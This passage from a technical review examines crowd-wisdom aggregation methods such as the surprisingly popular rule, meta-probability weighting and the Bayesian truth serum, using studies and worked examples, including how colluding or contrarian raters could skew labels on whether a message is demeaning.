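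Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in seven studies, with about 220 people in all. Three studies used 50 statements, one for each US state, that the state's most populous city was its capital. The participants were 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton and 33 other people at MIT. In another study, 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from 80 images whether skin lesions, already diagnosed by biopsy, were benign or malignant. In the last two studies, 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

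Across all the items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. Where the team measured confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. In every study, after correcting for chance, its answers agreed with the truth better than those of any other method.

The gains varied a lot, however. The rule made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, even though the team had chosen the general-knowledge questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them. For 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The rule rarely overturns the vote when predictions are that close to an even split.

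The last column gives the share of votes an answer had to exceed to be chosen, calculated by applying the formula b / (1 − a + b) to the average predictions in the studies.

| Study and answer | Share predicted by people who gave this answer | Share predicted by people who gave the other answer | Share needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art professionals, "expensive" | 53% | 14% | 23% |
| MIT students judging art, "expensive" | 46% | 22% | 29% |
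| State capitals, "false" | 51% | 27% | 36% |
| General knowledge, "false" | 55% | 41% | 48% |
| Dermatologists, "malignant" | 79% | 34% | 62% |

These figures pool easy and hard items, so the threshold for any one item could be quite different. Still, they suggest that the 30/70 example is optimistic. In that example, people who answered yes expected only 20% of others to agree with them, whereas in most of these studies people expected about half to agree. A knowledgeable minority of 30% would have lost with the average predictions from the state capitals, but would have won with those from the art professionals.

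In the art studies, both groups knew that expensive artworks are rare, so they leaned towards low prices when they were unsure. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same common knowledge once for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule removed this bias by reducing the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

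The people who answered correctly in these studies were often like the 30 in the example, who knew a fact or could spot something that others missed. But the questions about state capitals all invited the same common mistake of assuming that the biggest city is the capital. The 48% improvement is therefore a poor guide to how well the rule would work on ordinary questions, where the majority is usually right and there are fewer mistakes to correct.

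A small experiment that finds no significant advantage for the rule is only weak evidence against it. In simulations with ideal respondents, Prelec and colleagues found that individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the rule was almost always right in large crowds. Yet in simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule's advantage over majority vote was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

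### Tests on future events

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on future events, whose outcomes nobody knows but some people can guess better than others. Psychology students predicted 216 American football games from the 2018 season. Mechanical Turk workers predicted 110 races in that year's US elections, each judging 25 of them. Basketball fans from two online forums and students from a sport psychology course predicted 465 basketball games.

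All participants also took a quiz on the subject. For football and elections, the team reported separate results for the highest scorers. The basketball group as a whole already knew a lot, averaging 12.6 out of 19 on a quiz where other students averaged 3.4.

| Percentage of correct predictions | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
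| Football, top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, everyone | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule did best in the three groups that had shown their knowledge on a quiz. But among the top scorers on the football quiz, it beat majority vote by only two and a half games out of 216 (a tie counts as half), and Rutchick and colleagues call their overall findings inconclusive. In the mixed football group, it did worse than majority vote and barely better than guessing. It also did badly among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, which is another reason to be wary of asking raters to declare their own expertise.

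Rutchick and colleagues describe an earlier football study by Lee, Danileiko and Vi that had similarly mixed results. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule beat many media pundits but lost to a simple majority vote.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to find expertise without naming the experts. If the rule works well only after a quiz has picked out the knowledgeable people, then the quiz, rather than the rule, is finding much of the expertise. But forecasting may be an unusually hard test. In the state-capital studies, a minority knew the answer and could guess that others would get it wrong. Football forecasters who disagree with the majority may have no special information, in which case a surprising number of votes for the weaker team is mostly noise. A rater who recognises an insult is more like someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital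 of Pennsylvania than like a football forecaster.

### Tests on rankings and prices

When feedback asks raters to put several items in order, the original method would have people predict the share of raters choosing every possible order, and even four items have 24 possible orders. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) found a less demanding version in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*. Participants give their own top choice or full ranking, then predict the most common top choice or a ranking of the group's answers. An algorithm breaks the answers into pairwise comparisons, such as whether Russia has more people than Vietnam, and applies the multiple-choice formula to each one.

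The team recruited 720 Mechanical Turk workers and asked 60 questions about countries' populations, films' box-office earnings and paintings' auction prices. Each question received 20 responses in each of six formats. When participants had to pick the top item out of four, their own answers were about as accurate as random guesses, and so were their predictions of the most common answer. Combining the two gave significantly better results. With full rankings for both questions, the method also beat every standard voting rule the team tried, even though those rules used three times as many votes.

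Asking participants for their own top choice and a prediction of how others would rank the options worked better than asking for their own full ranking and a prediction of others' top choice. Participants found the two about equally difficult. A developer who can ask only one detailed question should therefore probably ask participants to predict other people's rankings.

The algorithm needs two settings to turn a predicted order into percentages, and the team chose them using 15 of the 60 questions. The reported averages appear to include those 15, so they may slightly overstate the algorithm's performance.

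*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) provides a larger dataset, with 1,152 participants. Its 720-person part matches the 2021 study in size and design and is probably the same data, so it is not an independent replication. The other 432 people compared five items at a time. When they gave full rankings for both questions, a standard voting rule (Copeland's, which counts head-to-head wins) produced a combined ranking that had a correlation of 0.03 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With the surprisingly popular method, the correlation was 0.85.

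When participants gave only a top choice and predicted only the most common top choice, the same comparison went from 0.10 to 0.24. In reconstructing the whole list of 36 items from these answers, one standard rule did slightly better than the surprisingly popular method, at 0.40 against 0.38. The results are strong when participants make detailed predictions but much weaker when they predict only the most common top choice. They also come from three topics with definite answers and participants in one region of the United States.

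Chen and colleagues got a less favourable result with 199 participants in Singapore. Each person saw 10 of 20 digital artworks, assigned probabilities to four price ranges, and then predicted the group's average. The team merged the ranges into "low" and "high" and applied a version of the surprisingly popular rule to these probabilities. The rule was right on 10 of the 20 artworks. The team's own method was right on 12, which is not a significant difference, and answering "low" every time would have been right on 11.

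Picking the price range with the highest average probability put none of the nine expensive artworks in the right half, while the surprisingly popular rule put four there. But the rule also called five of the 11 cheap artworks expensive, whereas picking the most probable range misplaced only one. In this experiment, the rule recovered some overlooked answers but overturned about as many correct ones. For 16 of the 20 artworks, the gap between the actual and predicted averages was too small to distinguish from chance, even with roughly 100 people judging each artwork.

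### A mistaken minority

Suppose the phrase in the message is harmless, but 30 raters have heard and believe a false rumour that it is a coded insult. They know that few other people have heard the rumour, so they predict that 20% of raters will answer yes. The other 70 have not heard it and predict 8%. Every number is the same as in the original example, so the rule again chooses yes, which is wrong in this case.

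No other calculation on the same answers and predictions could do better, because the two cases produce identical data. The 30 are also sincere, so paying them to be honest would not help. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be false if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

The rule offers some protection if the rumour is well known. Suppose the 70 have heard it, have rejected it, and think that 35% of raters will believe it. The mean prediction becomes 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 35% = 30.5%, just above the actual 30%, so "no" narrowly wins. This resembles the Philadelphia question, where people who know the right answer can also see why others get it wrong. The rule is therefore better at rejecting common misconceptions than obscure ones, which it can't distinguish from the local knowledge developers hope to find.

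Careless predictions can lead the rule to the right or the wrong answer. In the earlier example of 40 careful raters and 60 random clickers, suppose the careful raters predict that 5% will answer yes. If the clickers enter random predictions averaging 50%, the mean prediction is 32%, just above the 30% who answered yes, and the rule correctly chooses no. But if the form has a slider that starts at 0% and the clickers leave it there, the mean falls to 2% and the rule wrongly chooses yes.

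In a dispute about values, the rule will still produce a winner, but this will only be the side whose numbers the crowd underestimated.

A developer could treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to look closer, and have someone ask a few of the 30 what the phrase means. Their explanations would expose a rumour more reliably than any formula. This takes more work than automatic labelling, but much less than investigating every disagreement.

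### Rigging the predictions

A group of raters can also exploit the rule. Suppose 94 honest raters answer no to a harmless message and predict that 6% will answer yes. Six others agree beforehand to answer yes and predict 0%. The mean prediction is 0.94 × 6% = 5.64%, and the actual share is 6%, so yes wins. Under majority vote, the group would have needed 51 of the 100 raters.

More generally, if honest raters all reject an answer and predict that a share *p* of raters will choose it, colluders must make up just over *p* / (1 + *p*) of all raters to get it selected. That is about 29 raters in 100 if the prediction is 40%, but only one in 100 if it is 1%. The rule is most vulnerable on items where almost everyone expects agreement, which are also the items where a small, knowledgeable minority most needs the rule.

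Prelec and colleagues recognise that people may give dishonestly low predictions, especially on controversial topics. They suggest paying people for accurate predictions, for example through the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that also rewards answers more common than people predicted. A rater who predicts 0% when the true figure is 6% would then lose money. This should discourage dishonest predictions from raters who care more about the payment than the result, and may also encourage honest raters to think harder about their predictions.

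But paying for accuracy does little against a coordinated group, because the group can change the result through its answers alone. If seven raters answer yes and accurately predict 7%, while the other 93 predict 6%, the mean prediction is 0.93 × 6% + 0.07 × 7% = 6.07%. The actual share is 7%, so yes still wins. Paying for accuracy has only raised the number of colluders needed from six to seven, and those seven have made the most accurate predictions. It could even make the attack easier, because honest raters who expect no rigging and want to be accurate should predict close to 0% for a plainly harmless message, and then fewer colluders are needed.

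A developer could instead overturn the vote only when an answer beats its prediction by a wide margin, such as ten percentage points. This would stop both attacks and keep the original result, where yes beat its prediction by 18.4 points. But if only 15 raters in 100 had known the phrase, the mean prediction would have been 9.8% and the margin 5.2 points, so this rule would have rejected their answer too.

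## Weighting people by what they predict others will say

The surprisingly popular rule gives the developer an answer for each item but doesn't identify which raters knew something. Several related methods use raters' predictions of what others will say to weight the raters themselves. The developer can then give higher-weighted raters more influence over the label, or go back and ask them what they know.

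Most of these methods ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the 30/70 example, suppose the 30 raters who know the phrase give a 0.9 probability that the message is demeaning and expect the average across all raters to be 0.3. The other 70 give a probability of 0.2 and expect an average of 0.25. The plain average is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.41, so a developer who set the cut-off at 0.5 would label the message harmless.

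Palley and Soll's method, minimal pivoting, corrects this average without singling anyone out. Peker (2022) explains in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* that an average, like a vote, gives shared information too much influence, and that people's predictions of the average lean towards that shared information. The method therefore moves the average away from those predictions. Here the actual average is 0.41 and the mean prediction is 0.265, so adding the difference of 0.145 to the average gives about 0.56.

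Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, go further with meta-probability weighting. They weight each person's probability by the gap between it and that person's prediction of the average. The gap is 0.6 for each of the 30 and 0.05 for each of the 70, so one of the 30 counts as much as 12 of the others. The result is

(30 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.05 × 0.2) / (30 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.05) = 16.9 / 21.5 ≈ 0.79.

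### Why a gap can indicate knowledge

Martinie and colleagues also assume a common prior, here a probability π. Private evidence then moves a person to a new probability, q. Let A be the average probability the crowd would report if the message demeans, and B the average if it doesn't. This person expects the average to be qA + (1 − q)B. Before anyone sees private evidence, the expected average is simply π, so πA + (1 − π)B = π. Combining the two gives

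q − [qA + (1 − q)B] = (1 − A + B) × (q − π).

The multiplier (1 − A + B) is the same for everyone, so the gap shows how far private evidence moved each person from the common starting point. Someone who learned nothing gets no weight. On average, people with better sources of evidence move further and so get more weight. But this weighting doesn't guarantee a better answer on any particular question, because evidence can move people in the wrong direction.

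The example also somewhat favours the method. The ideal raters in the previous section were only 61% sure if they recognised the phrase and 14% sure if they didn't. Their plain average is 0.28. If they predict the average as the theory requires, minimal pivoting gives 0.37 and meta-probability weighting gives 0.52, which is barely enough to change the label.

### Tests on science questions and coins

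Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements adapted from American school worksheets, with 100 at each of five levels of difficulty. They recruited 500 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded 41 who admitted cheating, which left 459. Each person judged 100 statements, estimating the probability that each was true and predicting the average probability others would give.

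Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious, so the team pushed the weighted average towards 0 or 1 with the formula pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 2.5, a value from earlier forecasting research, 0.79 becomes 0.96. They then used squared errors to score each method from 0 to 100, a scale on which answering 0.5 every time scores 75.

The table shows how many points meta-probability weighting beat each rival by. For the last column, the team used the answers to the other 499 statements to find the best adjustment for the rival, but left their own method's setting unchanged.

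| Rival method | Rival unadjusted | Rival with the same adjustment | Rival with its best adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| A method that estimates how much information people share | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Minimal pivoting | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

All these gains were statistically significant. They were largest on the hardest statements, where the method beat the plain average by about nine points, roughly three times the improvement from minimal pivoting. On the easiest statements, it had no clear advantage over other methods with the same adjustment. This fits the theory, since most people know the answers to easy questions, so there are few hidden experts to find. However, the gains did not rise steadily with difficulty.

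The method also had no significant advantage on forecasts of college basketball games. Martinie and colleagues suggest that this crowd contained no experts. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

Peker's reanalysis of a coin experiment by Palley and Soll shows more clearly what happens without experts. People estimated how often a biased coin would land heads. Everyone saw the same sample of flips, and some or all also saw a private sample. In large groups, Peker's method had errors about 25% smaller than those of meta-probability weighting, but only about 7% smaller than those of minimal pivoting.

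This is probably because people with private samples had equally good evidence. If the shared flips were half heads, someone who privately saw nine heads in ten flips would have a larger gap than someone who saw six, and so would get more weight despite having no more evidence. On the science statements, where people did differ in knowledge, Peker's method and meta-probability weighting performed about equally well.

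*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) presents a version of the surprisingly popular rule that uses people's confidence. Unlike the original rule, it always gives more weight, in theory, to people with more informative evidence. It did better than the original across 500 problems. In the experiments, people who were right more often on similar problems also contributed more to the final decision. This is better evidence of hidden expertise than an accurate final answer, because it concerns the people who received the weight. But the 500 problems appear to be the same science statements, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

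### Contrarians also have large gaps

A large gap means only that a person disagrees with what they think others believe, so someone who enjoys disagreeing can have one without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose a message is harmless. Ninety-seven raters put the probability that it demeans someone at 0.1 and expect the average rating to be 0.12. Three contrarians say 0.95 and expect an average of 0.15. The gap between a rater's own estimate and the average they expect is 0.8 for each contrarian and 0.02 for everyone else, so each contrarian counts as much as 40 other raters. Meta-probability weighting gives 0.57, so three people in 100 have changed the label. With ten contrarians it gives 0.79, the same as in the original example, where 30 people had relevant knowledge. Minimal pivoting is much less sensitive to the contrarians, and gives 0.13 when there are three.

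The theory avoids this problem by assuming that people change their minds only in response to evidence, and by the right amount. Real raters may not update this way, and some may want to influence the label. Anyone who knows the formula can get the largest possible gap by answering 1 and predicting 0. In this example, two such raters would outweigh 98 honest ones.

A developer could limit how much one person counts. A cap of 12 to 1 would leave the original 30/70 example unchanged and hold the three contrarians to 0.33. But ten contrarians would still reach 0.59, and a cap low enough to stop them would also reduce the influence of people with rare knowledge.

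### Trusting the people who predict others best

Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, take almost the opposite approach. They look for people who accurately predict what others will say, whether or not those people disagree with the crowd.

Their work concerns surveys in which respondents say whether they would buy a new product and predict what percentage of others would say yes. In the model, credible respondents can tell whether the product is good and know how many people would want a product of that quality. The others cannot judge the product, so they predict a percentage between those for a good product and a bad one. For example, suppose 50% of people would say yes to a good product and 20% to a bad one. Credible respondents predict 50% if the product is good and 20% if it is bad, while someone who thinks it equally likely to be good or bad predicts 35% in both cases.

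Radas and Prelec measure accuracy with a prediction score:

score = Σ xⱼ · log(yⱼ / xⱼ), summed over the possible answers,

where xⱼ is the actual share choosing answer j and yⱼ is the share that the person predicted. A perfect prediction scores zero, and worse predictions have lower scores. In the previous section's example, 30% of raters answered yes. The 30 who knew the phrase predicted 20%, which scores −0.03 with natural logarithms. The 70 predicted 8%, which scores −0.21, so this method would trust the 30.

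Because real scores do not divide so neatly, Radas and Prelec fit a statistical model with two overlapping groups, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and estimate each person's probability of belonging to the high-scoring group. They then recalculate the share of yes answers, weighting each person by that probability.

They tested this in three experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 166 people in two groups considered nine products at three prices. For each product, one group said whether they would buy it, and the other could enter a lottery that committed the winner to buying it. The two groups' yes rates differed by an average of 12 percentage points. The correction reduced this to about 11 at best, which was not a significant improvement.

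The other two experiments, with 200 and 500 people, offered real products for sale. Stated intentions exceeded actual purchases by an average of 37 points. The correction significantly reduced this error, to between 27 and 29 points depending on the statistical model, but the corrected figures were still far too high. In the second experiment, 58% said they would buy a smart watch, the corrected estimate was about 50%, and 11% bought one.

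These results are weak evidence that the method finds knowledgeable people. Respondents overstated their intentions for every product in the last two experiments, so any procedure that lowered the estimates would have helped. Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the people they trusted were better informed or more attentive, and they suggest interviews to find out.

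Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version on questions with known answers in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*. Their method divides people into those who think a statement is true and those who think it is false, then follows the side whose mean prediction of the crowd's average probability is closer to the actual average. In their example, two people think a statement is false and four think it is true, and the average probability they give it is 60%. The two predicted 55% on average and the four predicted 75%, so the chosen answer is "false".

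On 50 statements about state capitals, judged by 89 people, this rule made two mistakes and majority vote made 24. The surprisingly popular rule and minimal pivoting made between five and seven. On the 500 science statements, this rule performed about as well as the other advanced methods. In both sets, people who predicted the crowd's answers more accurately also tended to be right about the statements.

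Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule finds the correct answer in a large group whenever people who are right also tend to predict others' answers better. The proof is sound, but it is hard to know whether this condition holds.

This rule can easily fail when few people have the relevant knowledge. In the 30/70 example, the 30 expect an average of 0.3, which is closer to the actual 0.41 than the 0.25 that the 70 expect. But if only five raters in 100 knew the phrase and each group gave the same numbers, the average would be 0.235. The other 95 would then predict it better than the five, because the average consists mostly of their own answers. With these numbers, the rule needs at least 11 knowledgeable raters in 100 to work, while meta-probability weighting needs only six.

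Accuracy does not exclude contrarians either. A person who disagrees with nearly everyone on purpose may know exactly what others think.

### Learning about people over several questions

We learn little about a person from one question, but a series of questions can show whether they keep finding answers that others miss. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) estimate the correct answers and each person's expertise together, without an answer key.

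Their model assumes that each person receives a signal, a piece of evidence that points towards one answer, and uses it to choose an answer and to predict how others will vote. The model then searches for the combination of correct answers, evidence and expertise that best explains the data. It allows for most people receiving misleading evidence, so it does not assume that the majority is right.

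Expertise, I, runs from 0 to 1. If someone with no expertise has probability p of receiving the correct signal, someone with expertise I has probability p + I(1 − p). On a question where p is 0.4, expertise of 0.5 raises that probability to 0.7. McCoy and Prelec do not allow negative expertise. If they did, the model could classify a small group that was always right against the majority as reliably wrong.

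The model made 27% fewer errors than majority vote when applied to one question at a time in the seven studies from the original work on the surprisingly popular rule. Its answers did not differ significantly from that rule's. Applying the model to all the questions in a study together improved the results further, but the gain was small outside two of the state-capital studies.

The estimates of expertise did better, correlating at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy, corrected for chance. But a rival model reached 0.74 using only people's votes and giving more weight to those who agreed with the consensus. Predictions therefore did little to improve the ranking of people in these studies.

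People's predictions of what others would say made the results more reliable. McCoy and Prelec recoded half the items as though the questions had asked the reverse, so that "true" became "false". The rival model's answers then fell to about chance level in four of the seven studies, because it had relied partly on people's tendency to answer "true". The results of McCoy and Prelec's model hardly changed. When they removed the predictions from their model, its results almost matched those of majority vote. The published version, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (2024), keeps the principle that the correct answer need not be the consensus.

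These tests suit the model because each person answered many questions about one subject. Someone who knows one state capital probably knows others. But a rater who recognises an insult from one neighbourhood may know nothing about the next message, and a single estimate of the rater's expertise would average over the two. A developer could run the model separately for each kind of message, but would first have to work out which messages require the same knowledge.

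### Do people with lived experience know what the majority thinks?

All these methods depend on what knowledgeable people expect others to say. There is reason to think that people with less power are good at predicting others. Blanche, the housecleaner in Wylie's example, has to understand her employers, while they barely notice her. W. E. B. Du Bois argued in 1903 that Black Americans learn to see themselves through white people's eyes as well as their own, a related experience he called "double consciousness".

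In *If I were you*, Milshtein, Serhan and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) found some support for such a difference. In two experiments, they asked Israeli Jews, the majority group, and Israeli Arabs, the minority, to put themselves in the other group's position. The Jewish participants found the other group's situations harder to imagine and less relevant and plausible for themselves than the Arab participants did. But people who can imagine another group's situation may still predict its answers incorrectly.

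Researchers who compare beliefs about another group with that group's real attitudes often find mistakes on both sides. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes a study in which large majorities of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence between the groups, yet each group thought the other opposed it much less. *Why partisans feel hated* (2024) found that most of the US Democrats and Republicans surveyed thought the other party disliked them more than it did. According to *What Do Older People Think That Others Think of Them* (2016), members of some stigmatised groups expect others to see them negatively.

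People do better with individuals they can observe. *ARRMA* (2022), a review and model of how pairs of people perceive each other, reports a median correlation of 0.58 between how people thought others generally judged their personality traits and how those others actually judged them. Students who shared living quarters also accurately judged how particular suitemates saw them. Blanche knows her employers this way, but a rater on a crowdwork platform has to predict the answers of strangers.

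None of this research measures exactly what a developer needs, because disliking a group is different from failing to recognise an insult aimed at it. Still, a rater who overestimates outsiders' hostility might also underestimate how many of them will object to the message.

People can also make the opposite mistake, known as the false consensus effect, and expect too many others to agree with them. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would do the same, while those who refused predicted 30%. Using one's own choice as evidence about others is reasonable, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out, but it can mislead someone whose experience is unusual.

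How well this weighting works may depend on how people acquired their knowledge. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, assume that people who reason further can predict the mistakes of those who stop sooner, but not the other way round. They asked university students how many times a circle revolves when it rolls around another with three times its radius. Sixteen people correctly answered four, and 134 answered three. People who work out that the answer is four can often see why others say three, because they considered it themselves.

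Kong and colleagues ask each person for an answer and for one answer someone else might give. Their method then ranks the answers so that, as far as possible, people who gave higher-ranked answers predicted lower-ranked ones. It ranked the answer "four" first. On another question, it found a correct answer that only three people gave, although 74 gave the most popular one.

People sometimes develop situated expertise as newcomers, like a teacher who learned the phrase after moving to the neighbourhood and remembers when it sounded harmless. Someone who grew up with the phrase may never have thought of it as obscure, and so may expect most people to know it.

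The effect of these mistakes depends on the method. In the table, the 30 still say 0.9, and the 70 still say 0.2 and expect an average of 0.25. Only the average that the 30 expect changes. The actual average is always 0.41.

| Average the 30 expect | Minimal pivoting | Meta-probability weighting | Who predicts the average better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | The 70 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.79 | The 30 |
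| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.64 | The 70 |
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.41 | The 70 |

If the 30 expect too little agreement from others, meta-probability weighting and minimal pivoting give them even more influence, while a method that rewards accurate predictions selects the 70's answer. If the 30 expect too much agreement, minimal pivoting soon fails, and so does the accuracy-based method. Meta-probability weighting keeps working until the agreement they expect averages about 0.81. It is therefore the most tolerant of mistakes by knowledgeable people, but also the easiest for contrarians to exploit.

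A whole crowd can also misjudge itself, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose every rater says 0.7 but expects an average of 0.3, because each thinks few others share their concern. Meta-probability weighting gives everyone equal weight and returns 0.7. Minimal pivoting adds the difference of 0.4 and returns 1.1, which the developer would have to cap at 1 because no probability can be higher.

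Developers can find out which of these mistakes their raters make by comparing each prediction with how the crowd answered. They can do this even if they don't know whether a message demeans anyone. Before choosing a method, they can use a pilot set to see whether dissenting raters consistently expect too much or too little agreement.

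## Paying for honest minority answers with the Bayesian truth serum

Every method so far works only if the 30 raters who know the phrase say so. If they answer no to match everyone else, the developer receives 100 identical answers and can't tell who knows the phrase.

Raters have good reason to do this when their pay depends on agreement. Suppose a platform pays a rater 10 cents for each answer that matches a randomly chosen rater's. One of the 30 expects only 20% of raters to answer yes, so she expects to earn an average of 2 cents for an honest yes and 8 cents for a no. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out that rewarding popular answers gives people a reason to lie whenever they suspect they are in the minority. A platform that doesn't pay for matches can have the same effect by giving less work to people who often disagree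 with others.

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. The truth serum sets each rater's pay using the same comparison that the surprisingly popular rule uses to choose a label.

### Calculating the score

Each rater answers the question and predicts the share of raters who will give each answer. A rater who chose answer k then receives

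score = log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σ xⱼ · log(yⱼ / xⱼ), summed over the possible answers j.

The first term is the information score. It compares xₖ, the actual share of raters who chose answer k, with ȳₖ, the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share (the average of their logarithms, converted back into a percentage). The second term is the prediction score that Radas and Prelec used to find credible respondents. In it, yⱼ is the rater's own prediction for answer j. The weight α can be any positive number and is 1 here.

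In the 30/70 example, the 30 predict 20% "yes" and the 70 predict 8%, which gives a geometric mean of 10.5%. The actual share is 30%, so the information score for "yes" is log(0.30 / 0.105), or about +1.05. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 88.2% and the actual share is 70%, so the information score for "no" is about −0.23.

The prediction scores are −0.03 for the 30 and −0.21 for the 70. The totals are therefore +1.02 for each of the 30 and −0.44 for each of the 70, which sum to zero across the crowd, as they always do when α is 1. A developer can convert the scores into money at any rate and add a flat fee so that nobody owes anything.

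### What raters expect before they answer

The 30 don't know in advance that yes will score +1.05, so the payment encourages honesty only if they expect an honest answer to score well. Suppose one of them takes her own prediction of 20% as the true share. She expects the raters who answer yes to predict 20% and the others to predict 8%. The geometric mean of the predictions would then be 9.6%, and a yes would score log(0.20 / 0.096), or +0.73. For one of the 70, the same calculation starts from a true share of 8%.

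| | Expected information score for yes | Expected information score for no |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 30 | +0.73 | −0.11 |
| One of the 70 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

Each rater expects to do better by being honest, even though they give opposite answers and agree that yes will lose the vote. Knowing the phrase is some evidence that other people know it, so one of the 30 expects more yes answers than the 70 do. She realises that their lower guesses will pull down the average prediction, so she expects yes to turn out more common than predicted. One of the 70 can reason the same way about no.

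The 70 gain only slightly from honesty in this table, but they gain more if they allow for uncertainty about the true share. In the earlier model of this example, 30% of raters answer yes if the message demeans and 4.3% if it doesn't. If raters weigh those two possibilities by how likely they find them, one of the 70 expects to score +0.01 for no and −0.42 for yes. One of the 30 expects to score about +0.39 for yes and −0.12 for no.

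### The theorem, and what it says about expertise

Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form a truthful equilibrium, in which each rater does best by being honest if everyone else is. The developer doesn't need to know what the raters believe. Like the surprisingly popular rule's theorem, Prelec's theorem assumes a common prior, independent evidence and a very large crowd. It also assumes that different evidence leads raters to make different predictions about the crowd, and that raters care only about their average score.

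Under these conditions the score also measures how much each rater knew. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues explain in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (2019) that, in the truthful equilibrium, a rater's score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true state of the world, plus an amount that is the same for everyone. In the 30/70 example, the 30 were 61% sure that the message demeans someone and the 70 gave this a 14% chance, so their scores should differ by the logarithm of 0.61 / 0.14, which is 1.47. Their total scores were +1.02 and −0.44, which differ by that amount apart from rounding.

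Raters earn more for rare knowledge than for common knowledge. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes the payment as essentially the information a rater has about the crowd beyond what another randomly chosen rater already provides.

This is close to what a developer looking for situated expertise wants, because the best-informed raters get the highest scores and nobody has to check an answer. But the score, like the surprisingly popular rule, can't distinguish rare knowledge from an obscure false rumour.

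### When raters have different beliefs about each other

The common prior implies that people with the same evidence make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that predictions vary a lot among people who agree, and doubt that anyone has a "prior" belief unaffected by their own opinion. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) treats the truth serum as requiring people to hold the same belief after observing something, and reports that no setting is known where this is reasonable.

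Some differences do no harm. If one of the 30 wrongly thinks that half the crowd knows the phrase, she still expects yes to be more common than the other raters predict. But suppose she expects 20% to answer yes and also believes that the 70 overestimate how easily people take offence, so that they will predict 35%. She would then expect a score of −0.45 for answering yes and +0.17 for answering no, so she should hide what she knows, even though she is well informed and the payment rule works as designed.

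She also has to trust the others to be honest. Suppose she thinks the other 29 will hide their view and answer no, and that the rest of the crowd will predict about 4% yes. Her yes would be the only one in 100 answers and would score log(0.01 / 0.04), or −1.39, while a no would score +0.03. People who are used to being outvoted may well expect others like them to hide their views.

There are other equilibria too. If everyone swapped the two answers, saying yes when they meant no, they would earn the same scores. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each person would lose by deviating, is either honest or a relabelling of this kind. A whole crowd is unlikely to swap labels by accident, but the result is less reassuring when people have different beliefs about what everyone else will do.

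### Making it work for small groups

The original payment can reward lying in groups as small as those behind many feedback datasets. Witkowski and Parkes give an example in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014) with three people who have each had a good or bad experience of something. All three start out believing there is a 70% chance that 80% of people have good experiences and a 30% chance that only 10% do. Someone who had a good experience expects a score of −0.45 for saying so and +0.30 for lying. In a very large group, the same person would expect +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

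The method fails in the small group because of how its formula estimates the actual share of good experiences. With three people, the formula compares each pair using only the third person's answer, and a correction to avoid shares of zero makes the estimate either one third or two thirds. If the third person had a good experience, the estimate is two thirds, but they predict 76%. If they had a bad one, the estimate is one third, and they predict 34%, which is slightly higher. Either way, a good experience looks less common than predicted.

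This contradicts Weaver and Prelec's remark that honesty is best on average even in very small groups. In their data, however, scores were fairly stable as the number of respondents grew from 10 to 36.

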